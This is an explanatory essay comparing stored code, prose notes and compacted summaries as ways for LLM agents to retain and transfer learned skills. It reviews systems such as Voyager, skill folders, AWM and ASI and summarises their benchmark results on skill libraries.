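# Stored programs and written summaries as ways for AI agents to pass on what they learn

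## What an agent with fixed weights can pass on, and where copying goes wrong

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the software carries it out, and the model sees the result before it requests the next one. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents write software, search document collections and fill in forms, sometimes for hours at a time.

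Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in most agents the weights then stay fixed. Anything the agent learns on the job must be stored elsewhere to be used again, and in practice it is stored in files. Some files hold programs, which a computer runs, and others hold prose, which a model reads. How accurately each kind preserves a lesson affects everyday reliability. It also affects whether selection, in which variants that do better leave more copies, could act on what agents pass on. This second question is more speculative, but selection can only build on traits that are preserved from one agent to the next.

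### The loop, the window and the files

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local machine and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

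Codex keeps these requests stateless, so each one must include the whole history, and the prompt grows with every tool call. This growth is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, including its own output. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the window. Models recall details less accurately as the window fills, so problems start before it is full.

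A fixed-weight agent forgets because what it worked out an hour ago exists only as text in the prompt, and is lost when that text is removed. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new. Developers could instead retrain the model on its experience, but *Metis* (2026), a study comparing notes with code as agent memory, points out that experience stored in the weights is hard to inspect and hard to move to another model.

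The simplest stored file is a page of notes. When Anthropic's engineers had Claude play Pokémon, it kept notes of maps, tallies and combat strategies, and reread them after each reset of its context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a more elaborate form, the skill folder, which contains a prose file of instructions and, optionally, other documents and scripts. At startup the harness puts only each skill's name and description into the prompt, and the model opens the rest when a task seems to call for it. Scripts are useful partly because they save repeated work. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions that Claude kept writing the same styling script. Some agents store little except code. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, keeps a library of JavaScript functions.

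### Who inherits

Inheritance here means passing a learned trait to another session or agent through stored material. The recipient may be a later session of the same agent, a copy of the agent, or an agent built on a different model, and inheritance gets harder roughly in that order.

*Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives an example of passing a finding to a later session. A research agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads eight long reviews of the organisms used to study aging, about 330,000 tokens in all. Suppose it establishes in one session that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate. Unless it writes that to a memory file, the next session starts with nothing to build on.

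A copy has the same model and harness as the original, and either runs alongside it or starts later from the same files. The notes may not need to be moved, because copies can share them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can work on at once, with memories stored as files that a developer can export. Two copies will tend to interpret a note the same way, but not always, since a model's output varies from run to run.

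A different model reading the note will have different habits and abilities from the model that wrote it. This happened in the *Metis* experiments of June 2026, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the notes and tools and GPT-4o, by then an old model, used them. Anthropic published its skill format as an open standard in December 2025 so that skills could move between platforms. One common kind of stored material probably cannot be moved this way at all. When OpenAI's service shortens a long conversation, it returns an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret. A later session on the same service can continue from it, but another company's model presumably cannot use it, and nobody outside OpenAI can read it to see what was lost.

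### Copying, rewriting and use

Fidelity is how closely an inherited trait matches the original. A trait can drift when someone copies the file, when a model rewrites it, or when an agent uses it, so it is too simple to call code a high-fidelity channel and prose a low-fidelity one.

A computer copies prose as exactly as it copies programs, so the claimed difference between them can only arise when agents rewrite or use them.

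Rewriting means that a model reads stored material and produces a replacement for it. Agents meet it in two main forms.

Compaction replaces an agent's long working history with something much shorter, usually a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents one such service, which by default starts compacting at 150,000 input tokens. The model writes a summary, and the service drops every message before it. The default instruction asks the model for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention the user's rules, although a developer can replace the instruction or add messages back after the summary. Compaction has been called "lossy by design". Anthropic's context guide warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop details that turn out to matter only later. Neither the model nor the developer can check for that loss when the summary is written.

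In consolidation, a model merges and rewrites stored memories, often into more general lessons. The feature described in Anthropic's *Dreams* uses an existing memory store and transcripts of past sessions to produce a new store, with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. It leaves the old store untouched, so a developer can discard a bad result. *Metis* also keeps superseded notes, marked invalid. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes each consolidation step as a lossy rewrite of the store, so keeping the old material is a sensible precaution.

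Code survives compaction well mostly because it sits in files outside the conversation, where models leave it alone. That depends on how people build agents, and it stops being true once a model edits the code repeatedly. In *User as Code*, Li (2026) stored facts about a user as Python objects, with Gemini 3 Flash as the main model. A version that kept an append-only log and periodically rebuilt the code from it scored 12.3 percentage points higher than one that revised the code bit by bit. Li attributes the gap to information lost in the revisions. Developers can catch some of this damage by running tests on a rewritten function, but they have no comparable test for a rewritten paragraph.

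Code and prose differ in how they are used. An interpreter executes code, and the same inputs normally give the same outputs, whereas a model has to interpret prose again each time. Li's system, for example, has a rule that compares a user's prescriptions with the user's allergies. A model writes the rule once as a function, which then runs without a model. If the rule were a sentence in the prompt, its effect would depend on how a model interpreted it at every call.

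A stored program can run exactly as written and still behave badly. In *Metis*, a text note is advice that the agent may adapt, or ignore if it doesn't fit. A defect in a tool, however, affects every agent that calls it.

### One lesson in three forms

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old logs out of an online file service. The agent searches, finds fifty files and assumes that is all of them, but there are 1,240, and the service returns only fifty per page. The user points this out and adds that the agent must ask before deleting anything. The agent now has a procedure to pass on (fetch every page) and a side constraint (ask before deleting), which is a rule about how the agent may do the task, separate from the task's goal.

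As a function, the lesson might look like this:

```python
def delete_matching(service, query, ask_user):
    found, cursor = [], None
    while True:
        reply = service.search(query, cursor=cursor)
        found += reply["files"]
        cursor = reply.get("next_cursor")
        if cursor is None:
            break
    if ask_user(f"Delete {len(found)} files?"):
        for f in found:
            service.delete(f)
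```

Each reply carries a marker, `next_cursor`, that points to the following page. When there is no marker, the loop ends.

As a prose note:

> The file service returns results in pages of fifty. Keep fetching until there is no next page, or you will miss files. Always ask the user before deleting anything.

And as one line in a summary of the session:

> Search is paged; found all 1,240 old logs. Next step: delete them.

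The function, the note and the summary all survive copying intact, but each lost something when it was first written from the original conversation. The user said "anything", but the function checks only deletions that go through it, so an agent that empties a folder with a shell command bypasses the check. The note keeps the full scope of the rule but leaves out the working details of the loop. The summary omits the rule and, worse, lists the deletion as the next step. It is still an acceptable summary by the standard of the default instruction, because it includes the state, the next step and a learning.

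Later rewrites affect the function, the note and the summary line differently. The function stays in its file. A note kept in a file also survives compaction, but consolidation might merge it with a dozen others into "the file service is paged; be careful with deletions", which drops the instruction to ask. The summary line gets summarized again, and by then the paging may look like a detail of a finished job and be left out.

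A later agent that calls the function gets all 1,240 files, whether its model is weak or strong. An agent with only the note must write the loop again and may get it wrong, or may decide that "clean this up" already counts as permission to delete. But it can also apply the rule to the user's email, which the function cannot do.

Suppose the service then renames `next_cursor` to `next_page`. The function looks for the old name, finds nothing, treats the first page as the last and stops at fifty files without an error message. The user sees "Delete 50 files?" and has little reason to object. The file is a perfect copy and the computer has executed it exactly as written, but the trait is lost and the agent is making its original mistake again. A crash would have been better, because the agent would have seen it. Jiang and colleagues list this brittleness as the main limitation of code skills.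 A model working from the note would read the reply and might well notice the new field. Fidelity in use therefore has to be measured against the trait, which here is fetching every file, and not against the text meant to carry it.

An agent may not notice such a failure either. In the *Metis* experiments, just having a tool that looked reliable made GPT-4o less likely to recheck the environment, even when the tool had returned an empty or wrong result.

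### Code that an agent calls and code that a model reads

Python code in a file counts as a stored program here only if the agent can call it as a tool. If the harness pastes `delete_matching` into the prompt, the model reads it like a very precise note and then writes its own code, which may reproduce the function exactly or may drop the `ask_user` line as clutter. *Metis* counts code snippets in the prompt as text memory. When an agent calls a stored tool, the model sees only the tool's signature (its name and inputs) and a short description, while the body runs as a black box.

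Existing products let an agent run stored files or read them. The PDF skill that Anthropic describes includes a script that extracts a form's fields, and Claude can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. Claude could also read the script as documentation, and Anthropic advises skill authors to make clear which use they intend. Microsoft's agent framework has one tool for reading a skill's supporting files and another for running its scripts.

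Whether the agent calls a stored program or reads its code determines what can be lost. An agent that calls `delete_matching` cannot skip the confirmation, though it could decide not to call the function. A model that reads the code can skip the confirmation, but it can also notice that the service no longer sends `next_cursor` and write code that works. A large library of programs may therefore pass on its lessons no more faithfully than prose does if the harness only shows the programs to the model.

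Even calling a stored program requires some interpretation. The model still has to decide when to use the function and what to pass to it, and it decides largely from the name and description, which are prose. If a consolidation pass shortens the description to "deletes files", the code is unchanged, but an agent that only wants a complete list of files has no reason to look inside.

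## Voyager and the skill folders that followed it

Voyager, the Minecraft agent from 2023, already depended on prose descriptions in this way. Its models are long out of date, but later skill libraries borrow heavily from it.

### How Voyager learns a program

Minecraft sets its players no goal. They gather materials, make tools from them and use the tools to reach better materials, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, had GPT-4 play the game by writing JavaScript functions that control a character. A new skill comes about as follows:

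1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt lists the character's inventory and surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed, and asks for something new that is not too hard.
2. GPT-4 writes a function for the task. The prompt tells it to keep the function general, because later functions will reuse it.
3. The harness runs the function and collects feedback. The game might report that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. The JavaScript interpreter reports errors, as when GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which Minecraft does not have.
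4. A second instance of GPT-4 looks at the character's state and judges whether the task is done. If not, it suggests a fix and GPT-4 revises the function. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.
5. Once the task is done, the harness stores the function. GPT-3.5 writes a description of it, and an embedding model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings.
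6. For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan. The harness turns the plan and the latest game feedback into a vector too, finds the five stored functions with the closest descriptions, and puts them in GPT-4's prompt.

The new function can call the old ones, so GPT-4 can write a function that makes a stone shovel without writing the code for mining stone again. GPT-4 could rewrite the five functions in its prompt, but when new code calls an old function, the stored version runs unchanged.

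The harness selects which functions to show GPT-4 by comparing each function's description with a plan, both written by GPT-3.5. It never searches the code itself, so if a description doesn't explain what its function is for, GPT-4 will not see that function, however well it runs.

A model also decides which programs enter the library. GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognize spider string in the inventory as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. That mistake only discards a good program, whereas accepting a bad one would be worse because later functions might call it.

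### What the library added

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other agents that they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds written reflections on its failures, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. Voyager made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average and AutoGPT after 92, while ReAct and Reflexion never made one.

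These ratios are weak evidence of the library's effect, because Voyager without its library still made a wooden tool after 7 rounds. It made stone tools after 9 rounds, slightly fewer than the full system's 11. The library first helped with iron tools (21 rounds with it, 29 without) and perhaps also with diamond tools, which the full system made in one of three runs and the version without the library never made. Without the library, the number of items found also leveled off late in the run. Other parts of the system had larger effects. Replacing the proposed tasks with random ones cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing self-verification cut it by 73%.

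A second experiment tested something closer to inheritance. The researchers emptied the character's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen. They also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT. Each entry below gives the average number of prompting rounds in successful runs and how many of the three runs succeeded. Each run was limited to 50 rounds.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
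|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| AutoGPT | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |

The library cut the work by between a fifth and a half, and AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve attempts with it, compared with none without it. Each task was run only three times, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction of the effect was consistent. AutoGPT also ran on GPT-4 here, so the programs were transferred to a different harness but not to a different model.

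### From programs to folders

The skill folders that Anthropic introduced in 2025 keep the idea of a growing library but change what it holds. The only required file is `SKILL.md`, which begins with a name and a description. The file-service lesson from the previous section might look like this:

```
file-cleanup/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/delete_matching.py
    references/api-notes.md
```

```
---
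name: file-cleanup
description: Delete files in bulk from the online file service.
---
The service returns fifty results per page.
To delete files, run scripts/delete_matching.py with a search query.
Always ask the user before deleting anything.
```

The folder loads in stages, so the model at first sees only the skill's name and description. Everything in the folder except the script is prose that a model must interpret. The script runs exactly as written, but only if the model picks the skill from its one-line description, reads the instructions and follows them.

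El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) point out in *SKILL.nb* that the format doesn't make an agent run the code in `SKILL.md` verbatim, so such code counts as prose too.

*Skill-as-Pseudocode* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used a public collection of 500 skills, only 54 of which came with an executable script. If that collection is typical, a modern skill library is mostly prose notes, whereas Voyager's consisted of programs.

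### Tool definitions

A tool also has prose in front of its code. The signature and description that the model sees form the tool's definition, in which a schema lists the arguments and their types. For `delete_matching`, the definition could be:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_matching",
  "description": "Delete all files that match a query. Checks every results page and asks the user first.",
  "input_schema": {
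    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"query": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

When the model calls a tool, the code behind it does the work. Invoking a skill instead adds instructions to the context, and the agent still has to do the work with its ordinary tools (Song and Wei, 2026, *More Skills, Worse Agents?*).

| | What the model sees when choosing | What it reads afterwards | What the computer runs |
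|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager function | Nothing, since the harness chooses by description | The function's code | The function, when new code calls it |
| Skill folder | Name and description | `SKILL.md` and any reference files it opens | Scripts, if the model runs them |
| Tool | Name, description and argument schema | The result | The code behind the tool |

A tool's schema makes some mistakes visible, because a call with a missing argument or a number in place of text will usually produce an error. Song and Wei argue that the wrong skill instead adds plausible but incorrect advice that the agent treats as authoritative. However, a schema covers only the form of a call, so a well-formed call can still go to the wrong tool.

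Li, Zang and colleagues tested in May 2026 whether the precision of a schema also helps when an agent only reads its skills. They used ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which commands need exact wording. An agent that has read a prose skill might type "put X in/on Y" where the game only accepts "move X to Y". The game then returns "Nothing happens", and the agent looks up the same prose again. The researchers converted the skills into pseudocode with typed inputs and outputs, placed next to the exact commands. GPT-4o-mini then won 82 of 402 games, compared with 47 using the ordinary skills, and used about 23% fewer input tokens. Both success rates are low, and the model was already old, so a model that understands prose better might gain less.

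### Skills written by people and by agents

Whether skills help depends a lot on who wrote them and how. The main benchmark is *SkillsBench*, which Li, Liu and colleagues first published in February 2026 and have since revised. Its current version has 87 tasks in areas from hydrology to office work. Each task comes with skills that people selected or wrote, and a test script checks whether the agent has passed. The skills may contain expertise for a class of problems but not the answer to the task. Agents attempt every task with and without the skills.

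Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code but 53.1% in OpenHands. Compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation added only 0.7.

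Agents scored lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In this condition, the agent first wrote a set of skills and then attempted the task with only those. Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 lost 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11.5. Jiang and colleagues report a loss of only 1.3 points on the first version of the benchmark, but the tasks and models have changed since then. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions.

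The agents wrote their skills before doing the task, so the skills held only what was already in the model and no lessons from experience. The experiment therefore does not test whether agents can write down anything useful. An audit of the runs found that some agents never opened the skills they had written, and that writing them had taken effort away from the task. Some of the content was wrong but stated with confidence, and the procedure had no step that would have caught the errors.

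Agents do better when they write skills after failures and keep only the ones that test well. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, March 2026) describes such a system. One agent attempts questions, a second diagnoses the failures, and a third writes or edits a skill. The system keeps a new version only if it ranks among the best so far on separate validation questions. With Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.9% on questions about US Treasury documents and from 26.6% to 38.7% on a set of difficult web searches. The evidence is limited because each Treasury configuration had a single run and the validation set for those documents had only 17 questions.

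*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, August 2026) provides stronger evidence, with five models, five benchmarks and three full repetitions. Its system also accepts a skill edit only if it raises the validation score. Average gains over no skills ranged from 12.3 points for Qwen-3.5-4B to 23.9 for Qwen-3.6-27B. The system keeps a separate wiki of failure patterns and rejected edits, which it never rolls back. Without the wiki, Gemini-3.5-Flash's average on four benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 48.7%. So prose notes helped here even when the agent doing the task did not see them, because they stopped the skill writer from repeating edits that had already failed.

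How much skills help also depends on the model's existing knowledge. SkillsBench found an average gain of 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (March 2026), which covers only software engineering, found an average effect close to zero, with a few large gains and losses that roughly canceled out. Some losses came from broad skills that distracted the agent from a narrow requirement.

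### What happens as the library grows

A lineage that adds skills and never removes any will end up with a large library, which makes the right skill harder to find. Song and Wei measured this effect in May 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. They took 38 task-model pairs on SkillsBench in which a skill was known to help, then added other skills until the library held 52, 102 or 202.

They sorted the runs into three groups. The agent either loaded no skill, loaded only helpful skills, or loaded at least one unhelpful skill (a "mixed" run). With *P* for the share of runs in a group and *r* for the pass rate within it, the overall pass rate is:

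```
pass rate = P(none)·r(none) + P(helpful)·r(helpful) + P(mixed)·r(mixed)
```

A larger library can lower the total in two ways. It can shift runs out of the helpful group, an effect Song and Wei call skill shadowing. It can also lower the pass rates within the groups, which they call context overhead, because a longer list of descriptions distracts even an agent that chooses well.

With 202 skills, the pass rate was 21 points lower than with only the helpful skills. Shadowing accounted for 14 of those points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 26. Context overhead accounted for the other 7, but its interval ran from −13 to 25, so the experiment neither establishes that effect nor rules out a large one.

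The agent more often loaded no skill than a wrong one, although "shadowing" suggests that a wrong skill blocks the right one. The share of runs without any skill rose from 12.0% to 38.5%, while the share with an unhelpful skill rose from zero to 8.9%. On a task about counting coins in a video, the agent did load a wrong skill, one for extracting video frames, in all 26 runs. *Skill-Use* (August 2026) found the same pattern. The main drop came between one skill and ten, and little changed between ten and thirty. In most failures the agent called no skill, so lessons stored intact in the library went unused.

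*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, calls the result a conditional case study because Song and Wei chose tasks on which a skill was known to help. An agent loses nothing by overlooking a skill that would not have helped, so the 21-point drop is not typical of what happens as a skill collection grows.

Estimates of where the trouble starts vary with the model and the setup:

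- *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) used synthetic libraries with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), selection accuracy there was 96 to 98% with up to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256.
- *SkillCoach* (2026) used real skill documents in July 2026. A lasting drop in selection quality began at about 45 distracting skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 55 for GPT-5.5.
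- *SkillZip* (2026) let a search system choose. As the library grew from 200 to 100,000 skills, the rate at which one existing system ranked the right skill first fell from 72.1% to 41.8%.

Adding skills can also help. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), performance rose with library size in every domain and leveled off near 200 skills, with gains of up to 14.2 points on Excel tasks. The results probably differ because Song and Wei's agents had a helpful skill from the start, so every addition was a potential distraction, whereas the agents in *RESOURCE2SKILL* started with none, and early additions covered common operations they needed. In a real library, early additions would help and later ones could distract.

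Searching the library first and showing the agent only a few skills reduces the harm. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks with live economic data. The agents solved 28.1% of the tasks without skills, 11.4% with all 50 skills supplied, and 28.3% with only the five best matches, about the same as with no skills. Having to choose among even a few skills can lower performance. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped when agents could decide for themselves whether to load a curated skill, and dropped again when distractors brought the total to five.

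The most encouraging fix, from *Skill++* (2026), changes only the skills' descriptions. It compares each new skill's description with those of similar existing skills and rewrites it to make the skills easier to tell apart. Before the rewriting, confusion between similar skills made up 28.5% of selection errors. Afterwards, such confusion fell to 1.5% of the original error count. This suggests that much of the harm from a growing library comes from the one or two lines that describe each skill.

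Other defects are in the skills themselves. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) borrows from software engineering the term "technical debt" and uses "skill technical debt" for lasting defects such as duplicates, missing checks, outdated code and interfaces that no longer match. Such a defect may not break any one skill, but it makes later retrieval and combination of skills less reliable. One example is the function that still looks for `next_cursor` after the service has renamed it.

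Their evidence that debt builds up is limited. They had 229 real skills and added deliberately damaged copies to make libraries of up to 2,000. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of an agent that found skills by search fell from 43.4% with 200 skills to 35.9% with 2,000. For an agent that asked the model to rank the skills, the rate fell only from 51.0% to 49.4%. Automatic cleanup of the 200-skill library raised success rates by at most 2.9 percentage points across seven agents. Nobody seems to have measured how fast debt builds up in a library that agents have used for months.

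### Letting evidence decide what becomes code

El Hattami and colleagues built SKILL.nb, published in June 2026, to let an agent choose between code and prose for each step of a skill. It stores each web task as a notebook, a file that mixes text with executable cells. Every step has a short statement of its purpose and a prose procedure. A step may also have code, with one check to run before the step and another after it.

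When the agent reaches a step, it tries the code first. If a check fails, it follows the prose procedure, and if that also fails, it has only the statement of purpose to work from. The system turns a step into code only after enough past runs have supported it, and returns the step to prose if it has needed too many accepted repairs. Each change must pass validation before it enters the library.

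On 812 web tasks, the system succeeded on 53.7%. ReasoningBank, which retrieves prose lessons, reached 49.8%, and Agent Workflow Memory, which retrieves written workflows, reached 46.4%. An ablation on 258 hard tasks helps explain the difference. Regression here means the percentage of cases in which an update broke something that had worked.

| Version | Success (%) | Regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
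| Full system | 38.4 | 3.3 |
| Prose only | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| Code only | 31.0 | 14.7 |
| No checks | 32.6 | 18.6 |

Code alone did slightly worse than prose alone, and using both together did better than either. Most of the advantage disappeared without the checks, which makes sense because the agent then has no reliable way to notice that its code has stopped working.

The researchers also tested what happens when a website changes. They let each system learn 180 tasks on version 15.7 of GitLab, a site for managming software projects, then froze its memory and moved the system to version 18.9. SKILL.nb solved 111 tasks with its old notebooks and 110 when it started fresh on the new version. ReasoningBank solved 70 with its old memory and 90 without it, and the figures for Agent Workflow Memory were 62 and 88.

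After the redesign, the old prose memories were as out of date as any script, because they contained identifiers of particular buttons and procedures that depended on the page layout. SKILL.nb avoided the loss because it detected when a step no longer worked and still had a more general version to use instead. But its old notebooks gave it no measurable advantage over a fresh start either.

### Skills written by another model

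A skill can also fail because the model using it is not the one that wrote it. Tang and colleagues tested this by giving skills developed by one model to other models. They put the full text of the skills in the recipient's prompt, so the recipient did not have to find them. The table shows the percentage of spreadsheet tasks solved.

| Recipient | No skills | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
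|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B helped every recipient. Qwen-3.5-9B reached 50.5% with them, compared with 33.6% using skills it had developed itself. Skills from the smallest model helped that model a little but lowered Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%.

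Tang and colleagues found two causes for the failures. The small model had learned to avoid errors by sticking to single-line Python commands and fixed rules for converting text. Those workarounds suited its weaknesses, but they kept Gemini from writing the complete scripts it would otherwise have used. The skills also prescribed many separate diagnostic steps, and Gemini could run out of its allowed number of actions before finishing. The skills reached Gemini intact and changed its behavior, but they passed on the weaker model's habits along with what it had learned.

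A weak model can still write useful skills. On a set of mathematics problems, skills written by Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 33.9% to 73.1%, while skills Gemma wrote itself raised it to only 56.7%. Tang and colleagues suggest that skills transfer well between models when they capture a general procedure and badly when they capture a workaround. This seems right, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and a developer would still have to test a skill on the new model to know which kind it is.

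A model can also write a good procedure that it can't follow reliably itself. On questions about long documents, Qwen-3.5-4B's score fell from 30.2% to 28.5% when it used search instructions it had written, because it lost track of them in the long text and went back to its usual way of reading. With the same instructions, Qwen-3.6-27B improved from 42.1% to 52.9%.

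## Web agents that store skills as programs or as text

A skill folder can hold both prose and code, and a benchmark score for the whole folder doesn't separate their effects. Two agents that operate a web browser allow a closer comparison. The harness gives the model a text listing of the page, with an ID for every button and field, and the model replies with commands such as `click` and `fill`. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), from September 2024, stores what it learns as text for the model to read. Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which some of the same researchers built in April 2025, stores what it learns as functions it can call.

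### AWM: workflows that the agent reads

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, gave their agent a stream of tasks on one website at a time. After each task, a language model judged from the record whether the agent had succeeded. If it had, a model extracted routines from parts of the task that might be useful again, such as searching for a product, and replaced details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" became "{product-name}". The harness added these routines, called workflows, to the prompt for later tasks.

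A workflow has a short description and a list of steps. Each step describes the state of the page, explains the next action and gives that action as a command. The commands look like code, but the agent only reads them and has to issue its own commands. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then extended the workflow to look up the place's zip code.

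With GPT-4, AWM solved 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that include a shop, its administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. The best earlier agent without hand-written knowledge of the sites had solved 23.5%.

AWM stores workflows without trying them out first, so some come from attempts that the judge wrongly accepted. Wang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that these can lower performance. Separately, AWM's memories can get worse as a model keeps updating them.

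The same researchers tested whether the format mattered, using Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites. Replacing the commands in the workflows with plain sentences barely changed the share of correct steps, from 45.1% to 45.4%. When they also let the agent call a workflow as a single action, the share rose to 46.4%, but the agent called workflows in only 18.5% of tasks. A called workflow also can't adapt if the page changes while it runs. For example, typing "New York" into a flight search may open a list of nearby airports. An agent working step by step can choose from that list, but a fixed sequence of commands continues without making a choice.

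### ASI: functions that must pass a test

ASI also learns from a stream of tasks and starts with a judge. It then goes through several more steps before it stores anything:

1. If the judge accepts the attempt, a model cleans the record by condensing the agent's long reasoning at each step into a line about what it did.
2. A model writes one or more short Python functions that cover reusable parts of the task. The prompt asks for functions general enough for similar tasks, and it forbids code that catches errors and carries on.
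3. The model rewrites the original sequence of actions so that it calls the new functions.
4. The harness cuts off any ordinary actions that come after the last function call.
5. The harness runs this shortened sequence on the website, and the agent finishes the task from there.
6. The new functions enter the library only if the rerun passes three checks. The judge must accept the result, the rerun must have called at least one new function, and every such call must have changed the page.

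The fourth step prevents the rerun from succeeding just by repeating the original answer. If the task was to find the price of a printer, the original record ends with a message telling the user the price. A rerun that kept this message would give the right answer even if the new function had done nothing useful. With the message removed, the agent has to find the price again from wherever the function has left the browser.

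Voyager also ran its functions before storing them, but it wrote each one to attempt the task. ASI writes its functions after the agent has succeeded with ordinary clicks, so it needs a second run to test them.

A skill for searching a shop shows how the two formats differ. In outline, ASI's `search_product` function might look like this:

```python
def search_product(box_id, query):
    click(box_id)
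    fill(box_id, query)
    keyboard_press("Enter")
```

A text workflow from a session in which the user wanted the cheapest headphones might read:

> To search for a product, click the search box, type {product-name} and press Enter. The results appear. Sort them by price, lowest first.

The last sentence came from that user's request and has nothing to do with searching. A text skill can easily keep such a step by accident, because a model reads the step as part of the procedure and nobody runs it to see what it does. Writing a short function with named inputs encourages the model to leave out details specific to one task.

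*Demystifying Agent Skills* (August 2026) compared written skills distilled from past attempts with workflow memory taken more directly from them. Agents passed 61.9% of 528 runs with the distilled skills and 55.9% with the workflow memory, which tended to preserve too much of the original process. However, agents did not clearly do better with the distilled skills than with no skills. The difference was 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from −2.3 to 8.0.

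ASI's checks establish that a function works at least once, but not that it will be useful elsewhere. The rerun repeats the task that the function came from, on the same website. If `search_product` also sorted by price, it would pass, because the original user wanted the results sorted.

They still make ASI much more selective than AWM. ASI added skills in 15.6% of turns, compared with 31.4% for AWM.

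### Results on WebArena

ASI's developers tested both systems on WebArena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent solved 32.7% of tasks with no memory, 36.3% with AWM and 40.4% with ASI. The developers describe ASI's advantage as 23.5% over no memory and 11.3% over AWM. These are relative gains, equivalent to 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points.

ASI also used 10.7% to 15.3% fewer steps than the other two agents. A function call counts as one step however many clicks it performs, so the step count measures how often the model had to decide what to do, not how much happened in the browser. Taking fewer steps still saves computation, since each decision requires a call to the model.

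The saving was larger on long tasks that ASI's developers wrote to include repeated work. In one, the user has moved and needs to change both a billing and a shipping address. The agent without memory used all 50 of its allowed steps without finishing. AWM finished in 27 steps, and ASI finished in 4 by calling one function to open the address settings and another to fill in the details. Across five websites, ASI completed an average of 80% of the checkpoints in such tasks, compared with 59% for AWM and 41% for the agent without memory. These tasks suit stored functions unusually well, so the result is weak evidence of how ASI would perform in ordinary browsing.

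*SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reran the two systems in June 2026 on single-site WebArena tasks. It also tested Contextual Experience Replay (CER), which retrieves relevant past experiences for the agent to consult. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Memory | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 16.5 |
| AWM | 27.7 | 15.6 |
| ASI | 32.9 | 20.7 |
| CER | 33.9 | 22.3 |

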